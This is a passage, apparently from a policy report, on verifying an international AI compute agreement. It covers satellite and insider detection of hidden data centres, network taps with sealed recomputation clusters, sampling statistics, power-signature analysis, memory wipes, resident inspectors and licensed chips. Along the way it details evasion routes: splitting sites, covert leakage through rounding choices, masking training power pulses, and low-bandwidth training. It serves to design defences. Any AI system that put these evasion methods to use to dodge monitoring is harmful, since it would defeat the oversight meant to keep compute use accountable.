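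Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail than a satellite can, but they need permission to enter the airspace and still show only the outside. Intercepting network traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips within the building and the owner can disconnect the site from the internet. Instruments on the ground can detect vibration and noise from compressors and fans, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. These can help to confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are no use for searching a country.

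### Insiders and intelligence

A secret data centre needs people to install the chips, keep them running and write the software, and any of them might reveal it. A site of 100 chips needs very few people, which is another reason small sites are hard to find. A project that needs top AI researchers is harder to hide, because their colleagues may notice when several well-known people leave their jobs and stop publishing. Some proposals would have governments monitor where such researchers work.

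Whistleblower laws help most against a company that is deceiving its own government. An employee of a secret state project can't rely on that state's protection, so the other parties to the agreement could offer asylum, a reward and a way to contact them without going through the local authorities.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often this would work. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 per cent, assuming governments had already dismantled the chip supply chain. The commenter also doubted that either power would try, since both would be afraid of AI by then. Another participant objected that each government would still gain an advantage by cheating, however low they had jointly set the limit. The AI Futures Project thinks that others would very probably detect a large covert project,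 but is less sure of this than of its other reasons for confidence. These are all guesses by people who do not work in intelligence.

Intelligence agencies can start monitoring AI compute before there is an agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that American agencies develop ways to do this that need no other country's cooperation. A government that uses what its agencies learn to accuse another country may lose its source if it explains how it knows about a site. Challenge inspections reduce this problem if a party to the agreement can name a site for inspection without giving the reason for its suspicion.

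| Method | What the inspected state has to provide | How a cheat could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | Nothing for foreign sellers' records, access for domestic ones | Front companies, false claims of scrapped chips |
| Satellites | Nothing | Small, underground or disguised sites |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly | The same, or refusing permission |
| Power records | The utility's cooperation | Its own generators, altered records |
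| Ground sensors | Access near the site | Damping the vibration |
| Whistleblowers | Freedom to speak, or to leave | Few staff, threats, isolation |
| Espionage | Nothing | Secrecy and counter-intelligence |
| Challenge inspections | Prompt entry to undeclared sites | Delay while it removes the chips |

The detection methods that a government cannot block mostly raise suspicions rather than confirm them. Confirmation usually requires entering the building, and a government with something to hide has a strong reason to refuse. An agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, so that stalling would have consequences.

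### How much could stay hidden

Plan A contains the most specific public estimate of a state's hidden compute. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the forecast world total is about 200 million. That would be about 0.25% of the world's compute then, but the same amount would be a far larger share of today's. The 2029 forecast should not be mixed with Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million, which counts existing chips regardless of speed.

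The figure also leaves out some of the chips that an inventory might miss. An inventory that found 98.5 per cent of 200 million H100-equivalents would leave 3 million unaccounted for, six times as many as the covert project has. Both numbers could be right if most of the missing chips were broken, scattered among small owners or split among several countries. But it would be just as reasonable to make the more pessimistic assumption that one government had collected a million of them.

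In *Plan A*, a list of further research the plan needs, Larsen (2026) calls the modelling of covert projects a "current best guess". The team disagreed about it while writing and remains substantially uncertain. He thinks more work could improve the estimate considerably, and asks whether governments or companies could soon make covert projects much less viable.

A project of that size would be hard to hide in one place because, with H100s, it would draw about 500 megawatts, as much as the largest cryptocurrency mines. Its owner would be more likely to split it, perhaps into fifty sites of 10,000 chips each. Each site would be harder to detect, but each would need its own builders and technicians. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one was exposed that year would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Slow links between the sites would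 also hamper training.

How much hidden compute an agreement can tolerate depends on the limit it sets. At 40 per cent utilisation, these are the times that a hidden site would need:

| H100-equivalents in hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
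| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 8 weeks |

A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can be expected to find, would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The same site would need eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give inspectors much more time to receive a tip or notice a suspicious photograph or an odd electricity bill. Sites with 100,000 chips are the main danger to the higher limit, but they are much harder to conceal.

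The two proposals with the 10²⁷ ceiling also limit cluster speed, at levels that roughly match what can be detected. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed. *Keep the Future Human* would forbid those above 10²⁰, or about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters is 16 chips, so unmonitored sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips would be illegal under its agreement but probably invisible from above. MIRI similarly expects sites of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100.

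The low limit could still be the right choice. A high ceiling is easier to enforce because it permits most of what MIRI is worried about. But enforcing the low limit relies on domestic police to find private clusters, and on spies and defectors to find a government's. The opening inventory also becomes unusually important, because a government that hid 10,000 chips from the inspectors at the start could finish a forbidden run before they had arranged their first challenge inspection, and would still have the chips for another run.

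Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail. They still do not recommend putting most research into it, since progress may be easier on tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites. Slower algorithmic progress would also help the search by keeping dangerous sites large enough for satellites to see.

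## Verifying what existing chips are used for

Inspectors who have found a data centre and counted its chips still have to find out what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this problem into two questions: whether the operator has described its declared work truthfully, and whether it is running anything else on the same chips. An operator could cheat either by reporting a training run as serving customers, or by accurately reporting its work serving customers while using one chip in fifty for an undeclared job. The auditor, who works for the other parties to the agreement, would also have to judge whether the agreement permits the work that was truthfully declared.

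Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle be enough by itself to answer both questions, so a cheater would have to defeat every layer in use.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | The most detailed view of the work | Hard to secure, and insecure chips may need replacing |
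| 2. Network taps | Devices on the cables log data for comparison with the declared work | Works with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| 3. Analogue sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Works with existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
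| 5. Interviews | Auditors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well the staff can lie |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | May need no cooperation | Hard for other countries to check |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. They work because large AI projects involve many people. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, respectively. A state could still restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and automation may reduce the number of engineers it needs. The hardware layers should produce firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve many engineering problems. Chip security features are also of little use where installed chips lack them, so taps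 and sensors are the main hardware options for now.

### From training records to network records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for auditing AI training. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and ask the developer to match each saved copy to a transcript. The two sides would test each match by rerunning parts of the training to see whether they produced the saved weights. A copy that matched no transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run.

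The developer could keep its weights secret by handing over hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the same fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file or, in practice, find a different file that matches it.

Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the security features the scheme needs. A developer might also be able to forge a transcript for training it never did, so auditors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

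Later schemes can do the record-keeping outside the chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe two ways for an operator to commit itself to a record of its work. One uses "confidential computing", a security feature of some recent chips, and the other uses networking hardware that fingerprints all the traffic. Either way, the operator later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Software there checks the data against the fingerprints and the rules. Only the result leaves the data centre, so the operator's secrets and the auditor's tests stay confidential.

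The Oxford group deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites and rules that cover even military and intelligence uses of AI. They concluded that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

### A tap on every outside cable

The best-developed retrofit records network traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes the whole system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the gateway that does the recording. The operator first puts its AI servers behind a guarded perimeter, with no connection to the outside except through monitored cables. The audit of a single customer request would then go like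 this:

1. The request enters the data centre and the model's answer leaves by the same cable, along with other traffic such as file transfers and engineers' commands.
2. A network tap calculates a hash for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest saying which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Days or months later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random.
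5. The operator feeds the matching originals into a sealed computer cluster in its own building, together with the model and settings it used.
6. The cluster hashes the originals. If one is missing or produces a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
7. The cluster runs the model again on the same input and compares the result with the recorded answer.
8. Software in the cluster judges whether the work was legal, for example whether it was inference on an approved model.
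9. The cluster releases its verdict and normally nothing else.

The operator has to commit to a record before it knows which parts the auditor will check. It cannot change an entry afterwards without changing the hash. The auditor can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator that cheats would have to anticipate future tests.

The taps are cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 Nvidia H100-generation chips serving a language model at full capacity produces about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A common format wraps each token in about 250 bytes of text, so the group sends less than one gigabit per second, which ordinary network hardware can handle. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier, the parts for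 the taps would cost about $885,000, or just under 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, and Deutsche Börse has 60 such devices recording its trading traffic in Frankfurt.

That figure covers only the parts. The operator would also have to pay for installation, guards, the sealed cluster and storage. At 600 gigabits per second, the operator would have to store about 6.5 million gigabytes a day before compression.

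### Secrets without a shared chip

The operator will worry that a tap built by the auditor copies its secrets, and the auditor will worry that a tap built by the operator leaves things out. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to developing a chip that both sides trust, although such a chip would solve this problem. A factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding anything to the layout, and even an electron microscope can barely detect the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

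In Cankaya's design, each side uses its own chips and checks the other's. The auditor relies on the tap. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as fused glass fibres, divides the light carrying the hashes and gives the operator an identical copy. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own data, so it would notice any extra information. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the operator's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at its own pace. Another splitter lets the auditor check that the hashes did not change on the way.

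The sealed cluster works similarly. It has three computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. All three receive the same inputs, and the cluster releases a verdict only if their outputs agree. Fast AI chips do the heavy recomputation, but they are too complex to trust, so they receive only the inputs and not the answer the operator recorded. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip could not fake a match.

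The two sides still have to agree on the splitters, the walls and the guards. Those are much easier to inspect than a processor with billions of transistors, but every monitored site would need them.

A secret project also has to get its results out of the building. An operator could hide them in parts of network packets that have no fixed content, or in the order and timing of the packets. The gateway would overwrite those parts with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither can choose the result.

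Signals could also escape by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks pushing these leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them altogether. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out. But that rate allows about 11 megabytes a day, enough for thousands of pages of text, so an operator secretly using AI systems to do research could still get the findings out.

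### How many records to check

Rerunning all the work would take another data centre, but a random sample is enough, as it is for finding dummy chips in an inventory. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

This assumes that a check always exposes a false record.

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
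|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, and its operator secretly trains a model on 1 per cent of them while recording the work as customer requests. Those 1,000 chips would need 29 days to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that the MIRI agreement forbids. If this makes 1 per cent of the records false, an auditor who checks 100 records a day has a 63 per cent chance of catching the operator on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within three days.

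Using 100 chips instead of 1,000 wouldn't help the operator avoid detection. Each check would be a tenth as likely to hit a false record, but the run would take ten times as long, so the auditor would make ten times as many checks. In both cases the auditor would pick about 29 false records, on average, before the run was complete. Using all 100,000 chips might help, because the run could finish in seven hours, possibly before the auditor had checked anything. If an agreement relied on sampling, the auditor would therefore need to sample continuously.

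Hardware failures and software bugs will cause some mismatches even when nobody is cheating. A cheater could blame every mismatch on such faults, but the agreement would soon collapse if auditors treated every fault as cheating. Cankaya proposes that the two sides measure the normal rate of false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches beyond that rate.

### Getting the same answer twice

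Recomputation has to reproduce the original answer, but AI chips often seem unable to produce exactly the same result twice. This is because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that keeps three significant figures calculates (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. AI chips add long lists of numbers, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model outputs.

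If the auditor accepts answers that are close but not exact, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token by choosing among the acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest leak their gateway leaves open.

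Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that nearly all of this variation is avoidable. The tests covered language models on several kinds of Nvidia chip with two widely used software packages. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results if they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size. Batch size is the number of requests that a chip processes together, and the contents of the other requests made no difference. Of these conditions, only batch size changes while a model is serving customers, so the operator would have to log only one extra number per step. The exception was software for some compressed models, which added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

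Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a full pass through a small model, Qwen 3 4B. An auditor could therefore check work without owning the operator's type of chip. Emulation is slow, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it takes around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. But if auditors reran a sample of one request in ten million, the checks would take only 0.1 per cent as much computing as the original work.

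Developers can instead rewrite the software so that batch size does not affect the answer. The version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for its V4 model.

These results are for inference. To audit a permitted training run, inspectors would need a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much busier cables inside it.

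Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed cluster. These proofs show that a computer performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. Using zkLLM, one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 of these chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the data centre's requests had broken the rules, even in a fleet of 200,000 chips. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would require about ten times as much computation. Researchers have not yet worked out how to include exact chip rounding in the proofs.

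### Work that leaves no record

All these checks test the records, so they cannot expose unrecorded work. Taps on the outside cables stop an operator from exporting the results of secret work, but not directly from doing it. This is a serious gap for a halt, because a government could train a forbidden model inside a monitored building, leave the weights there, and start using them the day it left the agreement.

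Taps on the internal cables would help, because chips exchange a lot of data during training. Cankaya estimates that taps on the storage network would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of a data centre's total cost, and taps on the optical links between chips 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The traffic between chips is too heavy to record in full, so the taps would sample it. They would also miss traffic that stays inside a rack, where chips increasingly communicate over copper cables that a glass splitter cannot tap. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, and an operator could complete a frontier training run inside one without sending anything past a tap between pods.

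Power meters provide a check that does not depend on the network. An auditor would estimate how much electricity the declared work should take and compare that with what the chips used. But in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 per cent would be enough to mask the use of 1,000 chips, which could exceed MIRI's limit in a month. The same error would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

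The rhythm of a data centre's power use may be more informative than the total. During training, chips alternate between computing together and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) illustrates this with a pulse of 0.9 cycles a second for training and 0.5 for fine-tuning, while inference has no steady pulse. However, power equipment can erase the training signal by suppressing a narrow band of frequencies around the pulse, leaving the rest of the pattern intact.

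Sensors closer to the chips make some of that equipment unnecessary. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electrical current in Nvidia H200 chips during training, inference and non-AI work, including training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

Baker and colleagues think classifying work by such measurements is useful but too coarse to answer either of their questions by itself. It may also become less useful over time. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as models gain more from computing at run time and from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction, because the model generates attempts during part of the training run, which is inference.

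Another approach is to make training impractical. Notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, since the training methods of 2025 move far more data between chips than inference does. A group of 256 H100s sends about 100 megabytes a second when it serves customers at full capacity. If its cables could carry no more than that, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take nearly three hours, and ordinary training needs thousands of updates.

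But developers are learning to train with much less communication. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with updates compressed 146-fold and exchanged only once every 30 steps. If this worked equally well for a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, the slow cables would only about double the training time. The slowdown may be greater than that, because Covenant-72B is much smaller and used only about 20 groups of chips, but governments shouldn't count on slow cables alone.

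An auditor could also destroy half-trained models by periodically wiping the machines' memory. To confirm that the wipe was complete, the auditor fills the memory with random data and then asks for the contents of random positions under a strict deadline. An operator who had kept a model in memory would have to fetch the missing random data from elsewhere. Fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 100 nanoseconds from local memory.

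Cankaya expects wiping the fast memory in a group of chips to take tens of minutes, but wiping solid-state drives would take hours. Researchers still have to show that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. If it works, wipes would make slow cables more effective, because an operator could save a half-trained model only by sending it out through a slow, monitored link.

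Few people are working on this kind of verification. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop of about 40 people who mostly agreed on what a first system should look like. They found essentially no community in mainland China working on treaty verification. Chinese engineers would have to examine and attack the design before the Chinese government could rely on it.

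### Resident inspectors

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments need not wait for new technology. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI systems could help search them. Inspectors might begin with the workloads that use the most compute.

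Inspectors with this access could learn why a team was running an experiment, which they could not learn from a network tap. They could also enforce more specific rules than a FLOP limit, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, or restrictions on which skills a company trains into a model.

The drawback is that the companies would have almost no secrets from the other government. Choussat and Khoja reply that those secrets already leak through job changes, publications and espionage. But an inspector with full access could read nearly all of a company's secrets, more than a spy would get. During a halt, this would be dangerous as well as commercially harmful, because a secret project could use what the inspectors learned, just as it could use the algorithms published under Plan A.

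The inspectors would also depend heavily on records from the operator's own systems. A company acting alone would struggle to keep false messages, code and chip logs consistent for years. A government directing the company would have a better chance, and could give the secret project its own staff and machines. Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors to those who counted nuclear warheads, but those inspectors were counting physical objects rather than reading logs displayed by the company's computers.

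Choussat and Khoja's optimism is hard to reconcile with the view of Harack and colleagues at Oxford that rules on data-centre computing are not yet verifiable. They disagree largely about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on protecting their most sensitive uses of AI, while Choussat and Khoja expect that governments will accept having those uses exposed if they are frightened enough.

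### Switching the chips off

Governments could also turn the chips off. Until remote monitoring is secure, an agreement would probably need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown of the chips, according to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website.

Verifying that chips are switched off is much easier than verifying an operator's description of the software they run. Inspectors could disconnect and seal the racks, then meter the electricity entering the building. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts in normal use and very little when its chips are off. Secretly running 1,000 of them would add about a megawatt, which would be obvious in an idle building but easy to miss in a busy one. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden generators and count the chips, in case the operator moved some elsewhere.

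Sealing the chips would stop the AI services they provide. In an example from Cankaya's study of network taps, a group of 256 chips earns $100,000 a day. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would lose about $78 million a day in revenue. The chips would also remain in the building, so a government that broke the seals could resume training quickly. Storing essential networking parts elsewhere, under joint guard, would make restarting take longer.

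The methods differ greatly in what they reveal. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be both operator and auditor, so each would have to accept both columns:

| Method | What the operator reveals | What the auditor reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Training records (Shavit) | Hashes of weights and transcripts, and access to sampled chips | Which chips it inspects |
| Neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Hashes and verdicts, with the originals staying inside the jointly secured site | Its tests, but only inside the same site |
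| Taps and sealed cluster (Cankaya) | Hashes and verdicts, with the originals staying in the operator's building | How its taps work, and which records it checks |
| Power sensors | Power use, which may indicate the kind of work | How its sensors work |
| Whole-Lab Inspection (Choussat and Khoja) | Code, messages, research plans and training methods | Who its inspectors are and what they look for |
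| Shutdown | The number of chips, their location and the site's power use | Very little |

The draft treaty allows governments to use different methods at different sites, partly because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse close monitoring of their data centres. The other side would then have good reason to suspect those sites most, and shutting down their AI chips might be the only check both governments could accept.

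If an agreement began suddenly, governments could switch off the largest clusters first and restart each one when its inspectors and taps were in place. Owners would want to install the monitoring quickly because they would lose revenue every day their clusters stayed off.

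## Designing a chip that runs only approved software

Taps, meters and resident inspectors check a chip from the outside, but a treaty-compliant chip would do part of the checking itself. It would start only approved control software, prove to outsiders which version it was running, and stop working if the parties to the agreement withdrew their permission. Phones already do some of this. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that every iPhone has a Secure Enclave, a separate security subsystem that helps keep users from running unauthorised apps.

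A commentary by struct (2024) compares the idea to digital rights management, the technology that keeps customers from copying films and games. In both cases the protection has to work against the device's owner. A film studio can tolerate some piracy, but a thousand unlocked H100s could, in about a month, complete a training run that the MIRI agreement forbids.

### The parts

Each chip needs its own private key, as it does for location checks. It also needs the public key of whoever is authorized to approve its software. Anyone may know this public key, but the chip's owner must not be able to replace it, so the manufacturer puts it in signed firmware or builds it into the circuits.

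Secure boot checks the firmware's signature each time the chip powers on. This isn't enough by itself, because the signatures on old versions stay valid. If version 5 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an owner avoid the restrictions, and version 6 fixes it, the owner could reinstall version 5. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in permanent memory that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 6, the chip rejects every earlier version.

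For remote attestation, the chip uses its private key to sign a report listing its identity, its firmware version and the value of that counter. An inspector with the manufacturer's record of public keys can check the report from anywhere. If the report has to include a new random number from the inspector, the owner can't send an old report.

The last part is a licence that expires. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes it as a small signed file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or runs much more slowly.

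Licences need to expire because the owner controls every cable that enters the chip, and so could block a command to switch off but can't stop a licence from running out.

### From power-on to refusal

Suppose a company wants to train a model on a cluster of licensed chips. In Petrie's design, each chip would go through these steps:

1. The chip checks the signature and version number of its firmware. If either is wrong, it does not start.
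2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. The licence must have the regulator's signature and this chip's identity, and its serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and does no computing.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
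5. The company's job runs while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The regulator can ask for an attestation report before it issues more licences, to check that the company has used the old ones and isn't stockpiling them.

Such licences would make hidden chips less useful. A government that reported 10,000 chips as lost would get no more licences for them, so to keep using them it would have to defeat the licensing system as well as hide the building that housed them.

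But none of these steps checks what the chip is computing, so a licensed chip could still train a forbidden model. A week's licence for 100,000 H100s would allow about 24 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the MIRI agreement permits in one run. To enforce that limit through expiry alone, the regulator would have to renew licences every few hours, and a network failure could then shut down the whole site. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same week would use less than 3 per cent of it. Licences lasting several days would therefore work for halting chips in an emergency, but enforcing a low limit requires a chip that can also detect what kind of job it is running.

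### What today's chips already have

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot, rollback protection and a way to cancel compromised keys. Petrie infers that the chip has the most important features for licensing, but he could not establish how much permanent memory is free to record used licences. Ansari adds that Nvidia fuses identity keys into the chip during manufacture and that the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, network traffic and power use. The counters exist for debugging, and firmware can read them.

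| Part | On the H100 | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | Yes | Assurance that nobody kept a copy |
| Secure boot | Yes, with Nvidia's signature | Approval by more than one government |
| Rollback protection | Yes | Proof that owners have raised the counter |
| Remote attestation | Yes | Reports that cover a whole cluster |
| Usage meter | Debugging counters | Counters that the owner cannot falsify |
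| Expiring licence | Not for this purpose | New firmware or new circuits |
| Enclosure that reacts to tampering | No | A new design |

Confidential computing isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and can show an outsider what code is running in the isolated area. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version did not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. Nvidia also did not claim that the system could resist sophisticated physical tampering (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

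Other companies sell similar parts. Intel, AMD and Arm have their own forms of confidential computing, and Intel On Demand unlocks processor features for customers who pay for a licence. Amazon uses its own network cards to keep its cloud customers' data separate. Aarne calls the existing technology a patchwork in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. He argues that governments can't require these features, or make agreements about them, until precise standards exist. A treaty standard would also have to fit Huawei's chips and Google's TPUs.

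### Four designs

Firmware licensing is the quickest option because it might work on chips already sold. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) proposed starting with exported chips and tying each operating licence to the terms of the export licence. A treaty could use the same method, but any chip that its owner hid without installing the new firmware would remain unrestricted.

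Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed two mechanisms in 2024. One was a similar licence, but a chip without a valid one would still run at 1 per cent of its normal speed. The other, called Fixed Set, would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips. This would make large clusters impractical without any need to check what job the chips are running.

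Low-communication training is the main threat to Fixed Set, as it is to slow cables. Ansari describes a related proposal to limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. If compression like Covenant-72B's works for a trillion-parameter model, sending a full update at 1 gigabyte a second would take only about seven seconds.

The third design spreads the licence check across the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building in thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block generates a random number and needs a signed licence for that number. It then counts down its own allowance and stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion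 transistors.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas attackers usually need to succeed only once. The off-switches still authorize only the use of the chip, not the specific job it runs.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is the only one of the four that examines the work a chip is given. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor. Data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in and out. It could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Governments could also have it block work that breaks the rules, which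 would add an inspection before step 5 of the licensing process.

The guarantee processor could be part of the AI chip or sit beside it. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for an outside team to add one is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which a data-centre owner can replace. A processor there would have access to the data that chips in different servers send one another, but would have to read the AI chips' memory separately.

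| Design | What the chip checks | Main weakness | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence (CNAS, RAND, Petrie) | Whether it has an unexpired licence | Depends on security features designed for commercial use | Near-term in a basic form, more research needed to resist a state |
| Fixed Set (RAND) | Which chips it is connected to | Training that needs little communication | Speculative |
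| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | Its licence, at thousands of points | Doesn't examine the job, and needs new chips | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG (Petrie and colleagues) | The job, against rules that can change | Complexity, and reliance on one enclosure | Needs research and development |

These ratings come from Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms, which found that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. For metering inside the chip, he suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states. An enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole system.

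*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly notes that the enforcement proposals are mostly policy ideas rather than circuits someone could build. It proposes slowing a chip by varying amounts instead of switching it on or off.

Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. Other researchers have used confidential computing to test a model while keeping the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing signed records of how a model was trained. These projects test parts of the system under commercial conditions, but they do not come close to showing that a complete chip can withstand attacks by its owner's government.

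### What the approval covers

Because permitted and forbidden work use much the same arithmetic, the designers have to decide what a signature approves.

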